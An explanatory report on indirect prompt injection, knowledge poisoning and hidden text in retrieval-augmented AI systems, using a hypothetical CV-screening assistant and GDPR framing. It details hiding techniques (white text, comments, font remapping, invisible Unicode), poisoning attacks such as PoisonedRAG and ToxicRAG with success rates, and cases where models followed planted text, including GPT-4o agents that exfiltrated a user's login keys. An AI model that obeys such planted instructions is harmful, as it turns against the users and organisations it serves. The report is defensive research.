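# Prompt injection, retrieval poisoning and hidden text in retrieval-augmented AI systems, and what they mean for data governance

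## How a retrieval-augmented system works and who can write to its sources

An AI assistant built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks things up before it answers. Software searches a store of documents for text related to the question and passes what it finds to a language model, which then writes the answer. Without this search, the model has only its training data, so it lacks information about last week's events or a company's private files. The search supplies that information without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues described the method in 2020, and *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto industry standard for user-facing language applications.

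This design also lets anyone who can add text to the store influence the answers, without breaking into anything or touching the model. An attacker can plant a false statement, which researchers call knowledge poisoning, or an instruction for the model to carry out, which they call indirect prompt injection. Either can be hidden text, which software extracts from a file but a person viewing the page does not see. If the store holds records about people, such as medical notes or job applications, a planted document is also a problem for whoever is legally responsible for those records.

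In a hypothetical example, a mid-sized company's recruitment assistant indexes the CVs that applicants upload, interviewers' notes, and staff emails about hiring. It can also read a recruiter's mailbox and save its own summaries to its document store for colleagues to find later. One of the several hundred CVs contains hidden text. OWASP, a security non-profit, describes nearly the same scenario in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in its list of risks for language-model applications. In OWASP's version, an applicant submits a CV with white text on a white background to a retrieval-augmented system that does the first screening.

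### From file to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from the raw source to the delivered answer. The first two run before anyone asks a question, and they remove much of what a human reader would use to judge a document.

A parser first turns the file into plain text. A PDF mostly records where characters go on a page and may not record which column a sentence belongs to or which row a number is in. Common PDF libraries extract pieces of text with their coordinates and infer the rest. *Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (2026) lists the common errors: the reading order breaks on pages with several columns, headers and footers land in the middle of the body text, and tables break into separate values. *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best web page extractors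 often drop emphasis, layout, tables and images, and cites work in which a single extractor discarded over 40% of the text it could have recovered. In the paper's own test, switching from one parser to another with the same Wikipedia articles raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 60.7% to 71.6%.

Some of the lost formatting carries meaning. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParseBench* that parsers often drop strikethrough, superscripts and indentation. A salary figure that an interviewer crossed out can therefore appear valid in the extracted text. They tested 14 parsing methods on about 2,000 pages of business documents, and the best scored only around 90% on keeping all the text, adding none and preserving its order. The team works for the vendor of the parser that ranked first overall, though that score reflects poorly on parsers in general. Parsers usually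 drop colour and type size as well, and hidden text depends on that loss.

A retrieval system can work without parsing documents into text. Wang and colleagues index screenshots instead, about 30 million of them for Wikipedia, and their system answered more questions correctly than the text-based systems they compared it with. The dominant design still works on text.

Software next cuts the text into passages, often called chunks. The crudest method cuts after a fixed number of characters, so the sentence "she did not manage this team herself" may end up in a different passage from the claim it corrects. Operators may also strip headers, footers and page numbers first. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, recommends this. It makes sense for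 search quality, but a document's author, date and "draft" label often appear in the header, and a passage loses these details unless someone stores them with it.

An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The passages and embeddings together form the index. An embedding captures roughly what a passage is about, but not who wrote it or whether it is true. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *TriShieldRAG* that FAISS, a widely used search library, does not track who owns a document or control who may write to the store, so the surrounding system must do both. Converting passages to embeddings also does not remove sensitive content. Ammann and colleagues review attacks that rebuild the original text from embeddings, sometimes with high accuracy, and conclude that embeddings need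 the same protection as the documents.

When a recruiter asks which applicants for a payroll job have run a team of more than ten people, the same embedding model turns the question into numbers. The retriever then fetches the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, using closeness as a proxy for relevance. Software combines those passages with the question and the developer's standing instructions. The combined text goes into the context window, which is all the text the language model reads at once, and the model uses it to write an answer.

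By this point, an applicant's claim that she led a team of fourteen and an interviewer's note doubting it may appear one line apart as ordinary text. A careful recruiter would weigh them very differently, but the system can do so only if someone has preserved provenance, the record of where a passage came from, who could edit it and what others derived from it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) adds that models often implicitly trust retrieved content because it arrives by a route the system controls.

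### Who can write to the sources

Attack studies usually assume that the attacker can add documents to the store. *ToxicRAG* (2026), for instance, allows the attacker one document for each question they want to corrupt. It leaves open whether any particular deployment would permit this, which is a serious gap for some systems. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the operator knows the sources in advance and few people can write to them. A recruitment system is at the other extreme because its purpose is to accept documents from strangers.

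A job applicant has full control over the wording, fonts, colours and layers of one file, their CV. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting-software company hireEZ and found hidden injected text in about 1% of them. They assume an applicant who knows that employers use screening software but cannot see its instructions or parsing rules, test versions of a CV against it, edit a rival's CV or choose the recruiter's question. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University's account of the study, reports the researchers' caution that some applicants may have unknowingly used templates that already contained the hidden text.

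Anyone with the recruiter's email address can add a possible source, because the assistant reads the mailbox. The sender needs neither an application nor an account. However, a search may never retrieve the message. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier research for assuming that planted text would reach the model. One earlier method opened a malicious email with a harmless company description to make it easier to find, but its retrieval rate was effectively zero in the paper's setting.

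Wiki editors can add or change a page and so reach everyone who asks about its subject. Mohanty and colleagues treat such a person as the realistic attacker, someone who can write to the store and knows the target question but cannot change the retriever, the embeddings or the model. Outsiders can similarly add text to a customer service system's sources through product reviews and support tickets. A website owner can rewrite a page at any time, even after someone has checked it, but depends on the system to fetch the page. The recruitment assistant does not search the web, so a site owner would reach it only if, for example, a recruiter saved an applicant's online portfolio into the file.

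Insiders have more scope to tamper with sources than applicants do, because an interviewer's notes carry the company's authority and an employee with editing rights can change a genuine document instead of adding a suspicious new one. Mohanty and colleagues discuss earlier work in which someone with valid credentials changes a published tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The document's embedding barely changes, so the search returns it just as before. Insiders are easier to trace where the company logs edits, since each edit is recorded under a name, while an applicant can use a throwaway address.

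The assistant's own output is the source people most easily overlook. When the assistant saves a summary of a CV, the summary becomes a document in the store and may contain anything planted in the CV. The CV is then a carrier document, one that contains planted text and can pass it on. The assistant has no aim of its own, but colleagues may mistake its summary for a neutral record. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traced an injected email instruction that an assistant had stored in its memory during its first session. The memory software was still supplying the instruction to the model before session 20. In another system, the software retrieved a poisoned record only because it had linked that record to a harmless stored fact.

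### Commands, false claims and training data

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a recruiter could use the chat window to tell the assistant to disregard its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party writes the command into something the model will read later, such as a CV, and a recruiter triggers it by asking an innocent question. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes direct attacks, where the attacker has access to the query, from indirect ones, where the attacker controls a document or web page. It also notes that the user is the victim in many indirect attacks.

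Knowledge poisoning needs the same access to documents, but the planted passage makes a false claim, perhaps of a degree or five years as a payroll manager, instead of giving a command. The model uses the claim as it would any other retrieved text, and a filter that looks for commands won't detect it. This seems to be the usual case among CVs, since more than 90% of the injected texts in Zhang and colleagues' data held no explicit instruction, only content such as concealed skill lists and fabricated experience.

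According to *ResumeShield* (2026), a measurement study of roughly 200,000 CVs observed that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many screening systems sort a CV into fields such as education and skills before scoring it. A false degree fits these fields better than a command does. The claim is plausible, but it is based on how such systems work, not on measured hiring results. Kingery reports that Zhang and colleagues, for ethical reasons, did not test whether the hidden instructions changed any outcome.

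Sources use these terms inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues call both hidden commands and hidden keywords prompt injection. OWASP files its CV scenario under "Data Poisoning", although the hidden text in it is a command. NIST lists knowledge-base poisoning as one technique of indirect prompt injection, while Ammann and colleagues count the two as separate risks. Xu and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which the attacker first acts, so they count a command planted in the store before the search as poisoning. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 list still ranks prompt injection first and has a separate entry for data and model poisoning. For an operator, the label matters less than whether the planted text contains a command or a claim, and one CV can contain both.

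Poisoning a model's training data differs from all of these attacks because the attacker tampers with the text from which a developer builds the model. NIST gives the example of a public dataset made up of web addresses, where an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. The effect is stored in the model's parameters, so deleting a file will not undo it, and it can carry over into products that others build on the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that planting a passage in a document store requires no access to the model's weights. It also leaves the weights unchanged. If the operator removes the passage from the index, later searches stop returning it, but answers and summaries that the model has already written from it remain.

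### The data-protection terms

The recruitment store consists largely of personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a candidate's phone number and an interviewer's opinion of the candidate. The company is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. If it rents the assistant from a software firm that handles the data on its behalf, that firm is a processor. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. Because alteration counts, a breach can occur without any data leaving the company.

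## Text that software reads and people do not see

A recruiter who opens the doctored CV sees two ordinary pages, with some empty space at the end of the second. That space contains, in white one-point type, a claim that the applicant ran a payroll team for five years and an instruction to any AI system that reads the file. The parser copies both into the extracted text, right after the applicant's last job, so the assistant works from a version of the CV that none of the staff has read.

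### Why the displayed page and the extracted text differ

PDFs and web pages contain text and directions for displaying it. A PDF viewer or browser follows those directions, including any that make text white, shrink it to nothing or cover it with a picture. A simple parser ignores most of them. This is usually sensible, because a word means the same in blue as in black, and it avoids the work of running a web page's scripts and applying its stylesheet (CSS), which sets colours, sizes and positions.

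The same file can also look different in different viewers. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that the code-hosting site GitHub strips styling from a project's introductory page, so text meant to be hidden with CSS is visible there. Other sites that display the same file apply the styling and hide the text. *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, written by a judge, warns that court software might "sometimes ingest one document while the judge reads another." A company looking for hidden text therefore has to compare the extracted text with what its own staff see.

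Most hidden text is harmless. Editors leave notes in web pages, scanners put searchable text behind page images, and designers write labels for blind visitors. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 3.4% of about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub. After automated filtering and manual review, they counted 2,281 items whose hidden text addressed an AI system. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the items with hidden text, so a filter that treated all hidden text as an attack would almost always be wrong.

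### Where text can hide

The simplest method is to make text hard to see. Most of the real CVs that Zhang and colleagues present as case studies used white text on a white background or very low contrast. One hid a long list of skills, another copied the job's own requirements, and another added a professional certification. A web author can also move text off the screen, make it transparent, cover it, or use a CSS setting that makes the browser leave it out. A parser that only strips HTML tags keeps all of this text. Getting the page's displayed text from a browser removes the elements the browser left out, but usually keeps white and off-screen text, because the browser did draw it. To catch that text, software has to check the colour, size and position of each piece of text, or use an image of the finished page.

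HTML comments are notes in a page's source code that browsers never display. Ordinary text extraction drops them, so they reach a model only if the system passes on the raw source. Many coding assistants on GitHub receive the raw source. Of the 107 popular GitHub projects whose introductory pages contained hidden text for AI systems, 105 had put it in comments.

Metadata is harder to deal with because a system may read it on purpose. Web pages carry preview descriptions and structured data that describe the page to search engines, and PDFs and Word files have fields for author and keywords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented, in which attackers put instructions off-screen or in structured data. One site posed as documentation for a programming library to run a payment scam.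 Plain-text extraction removes these fields, but it also removes some information about the document's provenance.

Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, rely on image descriptions and other labels that sighted visitors don't see. These labels appear in raw HTML and in the simplified page outline that browsers prepare for screen readers, which some AI agents also use. Tools that convert pages to Markdown, a simple text format, usually keep image descriptions too. An attacker can put any text in these labels. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint, describes a page whose author hid a paragraph from sighted visitors and also marked it so that screen readers would skip it. Since no human visitor is meant to receive such text, a filter could remove it without taking anything away from blind users.

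A scanned PDF often contains a picture of each page with an invisible layer of text behind it, so that people can search and copy the words. The text layer does not have to match the picture. PDF libraries normally extract the layer and ignore the picture, which is also why a search can find a name that someone has covered with a black bar. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden prompts in PDFs, describes a subtler trick that uses fonts. A font file contains a table that maps each printed shape to a character. If an attacker changes that table, the page can show one word while the parser extracts another. Checks on colour and size miss this because the text on the page is visible. The remedy is to discard the extracted text and run optical character recognition (OCR) on the page image.

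Some characters are invisible. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a set of "tag" characters that mirror the basic Latin alphabet and can spell out a message on a page that looks blank. Zero-width characters can carry coded data, or split a word so that a keyword filter misses it. Most parsers treat all of these as ordinary characters and keep them, and they survive copying into a plain-text email. A character filter or OCR removes them. Researchers write about this method a great deal, but Nakibly and Babo found invisible Unicode in only 0.09% of two million introductory pages. They decoded all of it by hand and found one instruction meant for an AI agent reading the page.

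### How common it is

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague (2026) report the largest count, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected commands. After checking the matches, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. They found 3,312 more by searching two services that index internet-connected servers, for a total of about 15,300 injections on about 11,700 pages. The additional cases came from targeted searches, so only the Common Crawl figure gives a rate.

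About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display. Most of these, 7,887 injections or just over half of the whole collection, were in HTTP headers, which are lines that a server sends before a page's HTML. A system that indexes the text of web pages would not normally store these headers. About 2,000 more injections were in structured data, and about 900 were in comments and page metadata.

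The 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements matter more for a document index. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, 2,703 of the injections were hidden and 236 were visible. Most of the rest had disappeared. Poor contrast was the most common hiding method, followed by other elements covering the text. The team counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5 to 1, the accessibility minimum for normal text, so someone looking closely could probably read some of it.

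Few people wrote original prompts. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the collection, and the most common was a request for random numbers. The search could find only commands in familiar wording, mostly English, so the true number of prompts is higher. It could not find false claims, so it would have missed most of the hidden text in the CVs in Zhang and colleagues' study.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Fooling AI Agents* that visible text was the most common way of delivering injected prompts, at 37.8%. Hiding prompts in HTML attributes came next, at just under a fifth. By contrast, only 8% of the page-element injections that Khodayari and colleagues could still find were visible. The two groups collected pages differently, and Unit 42 gives percentages without a total, so it is hard to say which sample is closer to what a company's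 assistant would encounter. Unit 42's most elaborate example was a scam advertisement with 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The team knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a real reviewer.

Sewani's ten cases, from April 2026, were all on live websites. Four were in comments, three used CSS, one misused accessibility settings, one was in metadata and one was in plain view. The cases were hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the technique is. They overlap with Unit 42's cases, since both include the same website that tried to make an AI agent send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani calls the technique "actively weaponized" but documents no successful attack.

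Google scanned several versions of Common Crawl and reported that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no underlying counts, so the rise could reflect a small number of pages. Most of the injections its researchers found looked like pranks, experiments or attempts to promote a business, and few used the advanced methods that security researchers had published. Google's researchers expect attacks to grow in both scale and sophistication.

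None of these surveys measured email. Common Crawl covers public pages, and researchers can't search private mailboxes in the same way. HTML emails allow many of the same tricks, so a phishing message could show its recipient a fake invoice while giving a mail assistant a hidden instruction. A mail provider would be better able to count such messages.

The rate is much higher for CVs than for any of these other sources. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of roughly 1%, more than a thousand times the rate for web pages. Part of the gap comes from their wider definition, which includes hidden keywords, but as many as one in a thousand CVs could still contain explicit instructions. Applicants have an obvious motive, since they expect software to read the file and stand to gain if it rates them highly.

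### How often models followed it

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injected prompt. Every model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked each response by hand. In the table, "raw response" means everything the server sent, including headers, and "snapshot" means a structured outline of the page as a browser displays it.

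| Page format | Model followed the injected instruction | Model gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following the injected instruction in 8% of plain-text runs. The other groups of models ranged from 2.4% to 3.4%.

The researchers' main explanation is that plain text removes the clues that a prompt was hidden. In HTML, an instruction may sit inside an element marked as hidden, but once a parser strips the tags, it looks like any other sentence on the page. The longer formats also overflowed some models' context windows, and those failed runs could not follow the hidden prompt. This explains only a little of the difference, because leaving out the failed runs would raise the HTML figure from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below plain text. Snapshots may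 have a further advantage because browsers leave some hidden elements out of them, so the model may never have received the prompt.

The plain-text figure could be too low. Only the raw format included HTTP headers, so any sampled prompt in a header could not have affected the plain-text runs. Most retrieval systems store plain text, so that row is the most relevant to a company. The tests used mostly crude prompts and a single summarising task, so the results don't predict how well a well-designed attack would work against an assistant with access to a mailbox.

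### Hidden text that protects content

Many of the people who hide instructions for AI are trying to protect their own material. Khodayari and colleagues counted 4,093 injections of this kind, roughly half meant to stop the reuse of personal information and half to assert copyright. Site owners can already use a standard file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but AI agents don't always follow it. Another 3,096 injections were meant to expose bots, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Employers also use this method to catch applicants who have software apply for them.

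Google's researchers found a page whose owner went further and tried to lure AI visitors to a second page, which sent them an endless stream of text. Unit 42's own article opens with a visible notice telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them.

Researchers disagree about whether such text counts as an attack. One of Sewani's ten cases is a hidden notice claiming that the copyright owner forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page. Sewani classifies it as denial of service, while Khodayari and colleagues treat copyright notices as defensive. Either way, the operator of a retrieval system faces a similar practical problem, because once the page is indexed, the model may receive an instruction that neither the operator nor the user wrote.

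### Courts, peer review and hiring

In July 2026, the plaintiff in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a self-represented litigant in Connecticut, filed motions containing white three-point text that instructed any AI model reading them to agree with the filing. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the court became suspicious because the documents had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) adds that the judge was reading on paper at the time.

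The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the text could not have worked. Judge Walter Spader Jr. sanctioned the plaintiff anyway, and the plaintiff may now file only on paper. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. The judge compared the hidden text to a secret communication with the court, one the other side can't see or answer. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* describes that comparison as the most significant part of the ruling, because it brings the practice under existing rules on fairness and candour. The plaintiff told 404 Media that the text was an "audit" of the court's systems. In a single informal test, 404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion.

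The judge also referred to a recent case in Brazil. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that a court there fined two lawyers who had used white text to tell the court's AI tools to review their petition without challenging it. Unlike the Connecticut court, the Brazilian court used AI.

Academic authors have also hidden prompts in their papers to influence peer review. Unit 42 lists review manipulation in papers among the earlier real-world cases, most of which it considers low-impact or anecdotal. *CrackedPDFs* cites experiments in which hidden prompts changed the scores, decisions and written comments that language models produced as reviewers. The tactic works only if a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot, and the author can only guess whether that will happen.

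An applicant has much better odds, because many employers run every CV through screening software. *ResumeShield* describes controlled experiments in which injected self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed once the practice became widespread. If about 1% of real applicants do it, the experiments suggest that it is still rare enough that it could help them.

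### Removing hidden text and what it costs

Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text is the most general defence. Software renders each page as an image, runs OCR on it and looks for words that appear only in the extracted text. *CrackedPDFs* describes PhantomLint, a detector that looks for such mismatches in PDFs and web pages. In the recruitment example, it would flag the payroll claim and the instruction, because neither appears in the image.

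The comparison has the advantage of not depending on wording. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for suspicious phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after basic filtering were false alarms, including security reports that quoted attacks. Comparison also produces false alarms, because OCR misreads words and image descriptions aren't meant to appear in the picture. Web pages can also change between the check and the indexing. Unit 42 found a page that waited before assembling its hidden prompt, apparently to avoid detection by an initial scan. Checking the exact copy that goes into the index avoids this problem. CVs are easier to check because the file doesn't change after the applicant uploads it.

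A person still needs to review each flagged CV, because automatic rejection would punish some applicants who had done nothing wrong. An applicant may have used a template that already contained the hidden text, as the Duke account of the CV study warned. Similarly, 60% of the GitHub items that survived automated classification contained only text from the projects' own templates, so the people who posted them had not written the hidden text.

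Invisible characters are easy to strip, but deleting all of them damages legitimate text. Persian uses a zero-width character in ordinary spelling, and many emoji need invisible characters to display properly. A filter that deletes them all could change how an applicant's name is stored and make the CV harder to find. It is safer to remove only long runs of tag characters, which rarely have a legitimate use in a CV. This does not catch white text or visible letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones.

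A company can also discard the extracted text and keep only pictures of the pages. The system can then run OCR on the pictures or search them directly, as the screenshot index of Wang and colleagues does. This removes comments, metadata, invisible characters and the PDF text layer in one step. It also removes image descriptions, which may be the only explanation of a chart, and the headings and links that help software and blind readers navigate a document. If the company replaces the original files with pictures, an employee who uses a screen reader may lose access to them. The company can avoid this by keeping the originals for staff and using the pictures only for the index, but it must then store and eventually delete two copies of every CV.

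Converting pages to images doesn't remove all hidden text either, because very pale grey text may be too faint for a person to notice but clear enough for software to read. The Connecticut plaintiff raised this problem with the court's sanction, arguing that faint text could survive on a printed page that a clerk later scans. A company that uses OCR should therefore also check for text with very low contrast.

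Nakibly and Babo tested the effect of deleting HTML comments by replaying the 43 attacks they had found on GitHub against five current models. One small model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, followed eight at least in part, and the other four models followed none. With the comments removed, the small model followed none either. But two thirds of the AI-directed hidden text on GitHub came from projects coordinating their own AI agents, and deleting all comments would also break that coordination. The researchers recommend filtering by author, so that a project removes hidden text from outsiders and keeps its own. For the recruitment assistant, that would mean strict cleaning for CVs and outside email and lighter treatment of internal documents, which a dishonest employee could exploit.

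None of these measures helps against visible text, which was the most common delivery method Unit 42 found. One such prompt was in the footer of a fake betting site, where few visitors would look. An applicant could put the false payroll claim in ordinary black type under "Experience". The picture and the extracted text would then match, and the system would index the claim.

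## How a planted passage gets retrieved and changes the answer

The payroll claim in the doctored CV has no effect until a search returns it, so it first has to outscore genuine text for one of the few places in the results. Then it has to change what the model writes.

### The scoring rule

Most retrievers score a passage by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the passage's embedding points in the same direction as the question's. If q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's:

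similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the length of each embedding, treated as an arrow in space, means that only direction affects the score. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The retriever sorts the passages by score and returns the top k. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) describes a k of three to five as common in practice.

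Suppose a recruiter asks who has run a payroll team, and the retriever returns the five highest-scoring passages (k = 5). The five best genuine passages, from other CVs and interviewers' notes, score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74. One-point type takes up almost no room, so the doctored CV can hold enough hidden text to fill three passages, which score 0.86, 0.85 and 0.83. The retriever therefore returns all three planted passages and only the top two genuine ones.

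The genuine passages scoring 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74 drop out, so the model never receives them. One of them might be the note in which the interviewer doubts the applicant's experience. A single planted passage would have pushed out only the weakest of the five, and would have needed a score just above 0.74 to do so.

### PoisonedRAG

Most later work builds on the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer, and can add a few passages to the store, but cannot read the store or send questions to the system's language model.

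A planted passage has to meet two conditions. It must score high enough to be among the top k passages for the chosen question (the retrieval condition), and a model given only this passage must produce the false answer (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because a passage that just repeats the question scores very well but contains no answer. In one test, such passages succeeded only 3% of the time.

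Zou and colleagues build each passage from two parts. The first part gets the passage retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself, because text that repeats the question is likely to score as similar to it. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can adjust the wording to raise the score further, which tends to turn this part into gibberish. The second part is a statement of about 30 words that supports the false answer. A language model writes it, and the attacker checks that it works on a model of their own. Producing a working statement took about two attempts on average.

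The team tested 100 questions from each of three public collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, with 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and MS MARCO has 8.8 million texts from the web. With five planted passages per question and no access to the retriever, the attack on Google's PaLM 2 succeeded for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Access to the retriever added little. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of retrieved passages that were planted from 96% to 100%, but the success rate stayed at 97%.

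In those tests the planted passages usually filled all five places. The researchers also fixed the number of planted passages among the five, which is closer to the recruitment example. These are the success rates without access to the retriever:

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
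| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When three of the five passages were planted, the system gave the false answer about 80% of the time. A single planted passage among four genuine ones produced the false answer about half the time, so an attacker does not need to plant a majority of the passages.

The system retrieved a planted passage for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed. This makes the attack hard to notice, because an operator who spot-checks the system with ordinary questions would see nothing wrong.

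The success rates are slightly too high. The researchers counted a response as a success if it contained the false answer anywhere. One GPT-4 response counted because it mentioned the wrong composer of a musical, although it placed him "in an alternate universe" and then named the right one. When people checked the Natural Questions results by hand, the rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

The models are also old; all eight, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2, date from 2023 or earlier. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, repeated the attack on the newer Llama 3 8B and got 72.6% on Natural Questions. *ToxicRAG* limited the attack to one planted document per question and measured 22% to 46% on four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families. That is somewhat below the 44% to 54% in the first row of the table, but the two set-ups differ in more than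 the model.

Thornton tested larger models in 15 scenarios each, so one scenario moves a score by almost seven percentage points. He skipped the search and gave every model two planted documents along with five genuine ones. GPT-5.3 passed on the planted instructions in 46.7% of the scenarios and Llama 4 in 93.3%. His planted documents contained dangerous security advice, such as how to switch off a login check, which safety training may teach a model to resist. A false line about someone's payroll experience would not trigger that resistance, so these results could understate the risk for a recruitment system. None of the models in these later tests was among the strongest available by late 2026.

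### Getting an instruction retrieved

A search is much less likely to return the hidden command in the doctored CV. The command is an instruction to software, while the recruiter's question is about payroll teams, so their embeddings are far apart.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* tested whether planted text gets retrieved from 11 standard search collections, which held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents each. The researchers added one planted item per question, for 100 questions in each collection. Each item contained an instruction to answer "Yes" whatever the question. Without any help getting retrieved, no item reached the top five results in any collection.

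The researchers then split the planted text into two parts, much as PoisonedRAG does. One part carries the instruction, and the other is a short string of words or word fragments added only to raise the similarity score. Software finds this string by generating thousands of random candidates, using the embedding model to score each one together with the instruction, keeping the best, and drawing the next batch from similar material. The attacker needs only the paid embedding service that anyone can use. A full search took up to 150,000 scoring requests and cost as little as $0.21 per question.

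A planted item with a string of only five to ten fragments reached the top five almost every time in seven of the 11 collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, needed about 15 fragments, which typically put the item in the top five more than 80% of the time. Repeating the question, as PoisonedRAG does, worked only about 20% of the time on ArguAna. On a collection of financial questions, the fragment method succeeded for 90% to 100% of questions with each of eight embedding models, and the newer and larger models were no safer.

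The attacker needs to know or guess which embedding model the target uses. Strings tuned on other models reached the top five for OpenAI's embedding model in at most 30% of cases. Strings tuned on OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% across all eight models. A company gains some protection by keeping its choice of embedding model private, but an attacker has only a few popular models to guess from.

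Models did not always follow the planted passage, even when it was retrieved. When the researchers ran the "Yes" attack from start to finish on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, it succeeded between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. They accurately describe nearly every model as vulnerable, but a typical success rate was closer to 60% or 70% than to 100%.

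The team also planted a single email in a real employee's mailbox from the Enron archive and asked an assistant ten ordinary questions about the mailbox. The email appeared in the top five search results in nearly every trial. In a system where several AI agents shared the work, GPT-4o then ran the attacker's code and sent out the user's login keys in up to 80% of trials. When one GPT-4o agent did all the work, this happened in at most 4% of trials. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code never saw the planted email and treated the request as coming from another trusted agent.

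### Attacks with one or two documents

An attacker who can submit only one short file may struggle to plant five passages per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore restricts the attacker to one text per question. In its attack, CorruptRAG, the planted text describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. One version (AS) uses a fixed template, and in the other (AK) a language model rewrites the template to make it look less mechanical.

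*ToxicRAG* puts the false answer in a story. The planted document first states the accepted answer, then describes invented events that overturned it, and finally attributes the new answer to a list of institutions. In the paper's example, the document says that cast lists named Greg Wise as Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but that newly found studio contracts show Hugh Grant had the part. The story explains why other sources disagree, so genuine passages that give the old answer seem to support it.

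The study compared five attacks on the four small models. Each attack used one document per question. AuthChain, an earlier method, combines a chain of made-up evidence with an appeal to authority.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
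| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

Once a planted passage is in the top five search results, its content seems to matter more than its rank. On the Natural Questions dataset, a PoisonedRAG document ranked first for 90% of questions and a ToxicRAG document for only 47%, yet ToxicRAG changed about twice as many answers or more.

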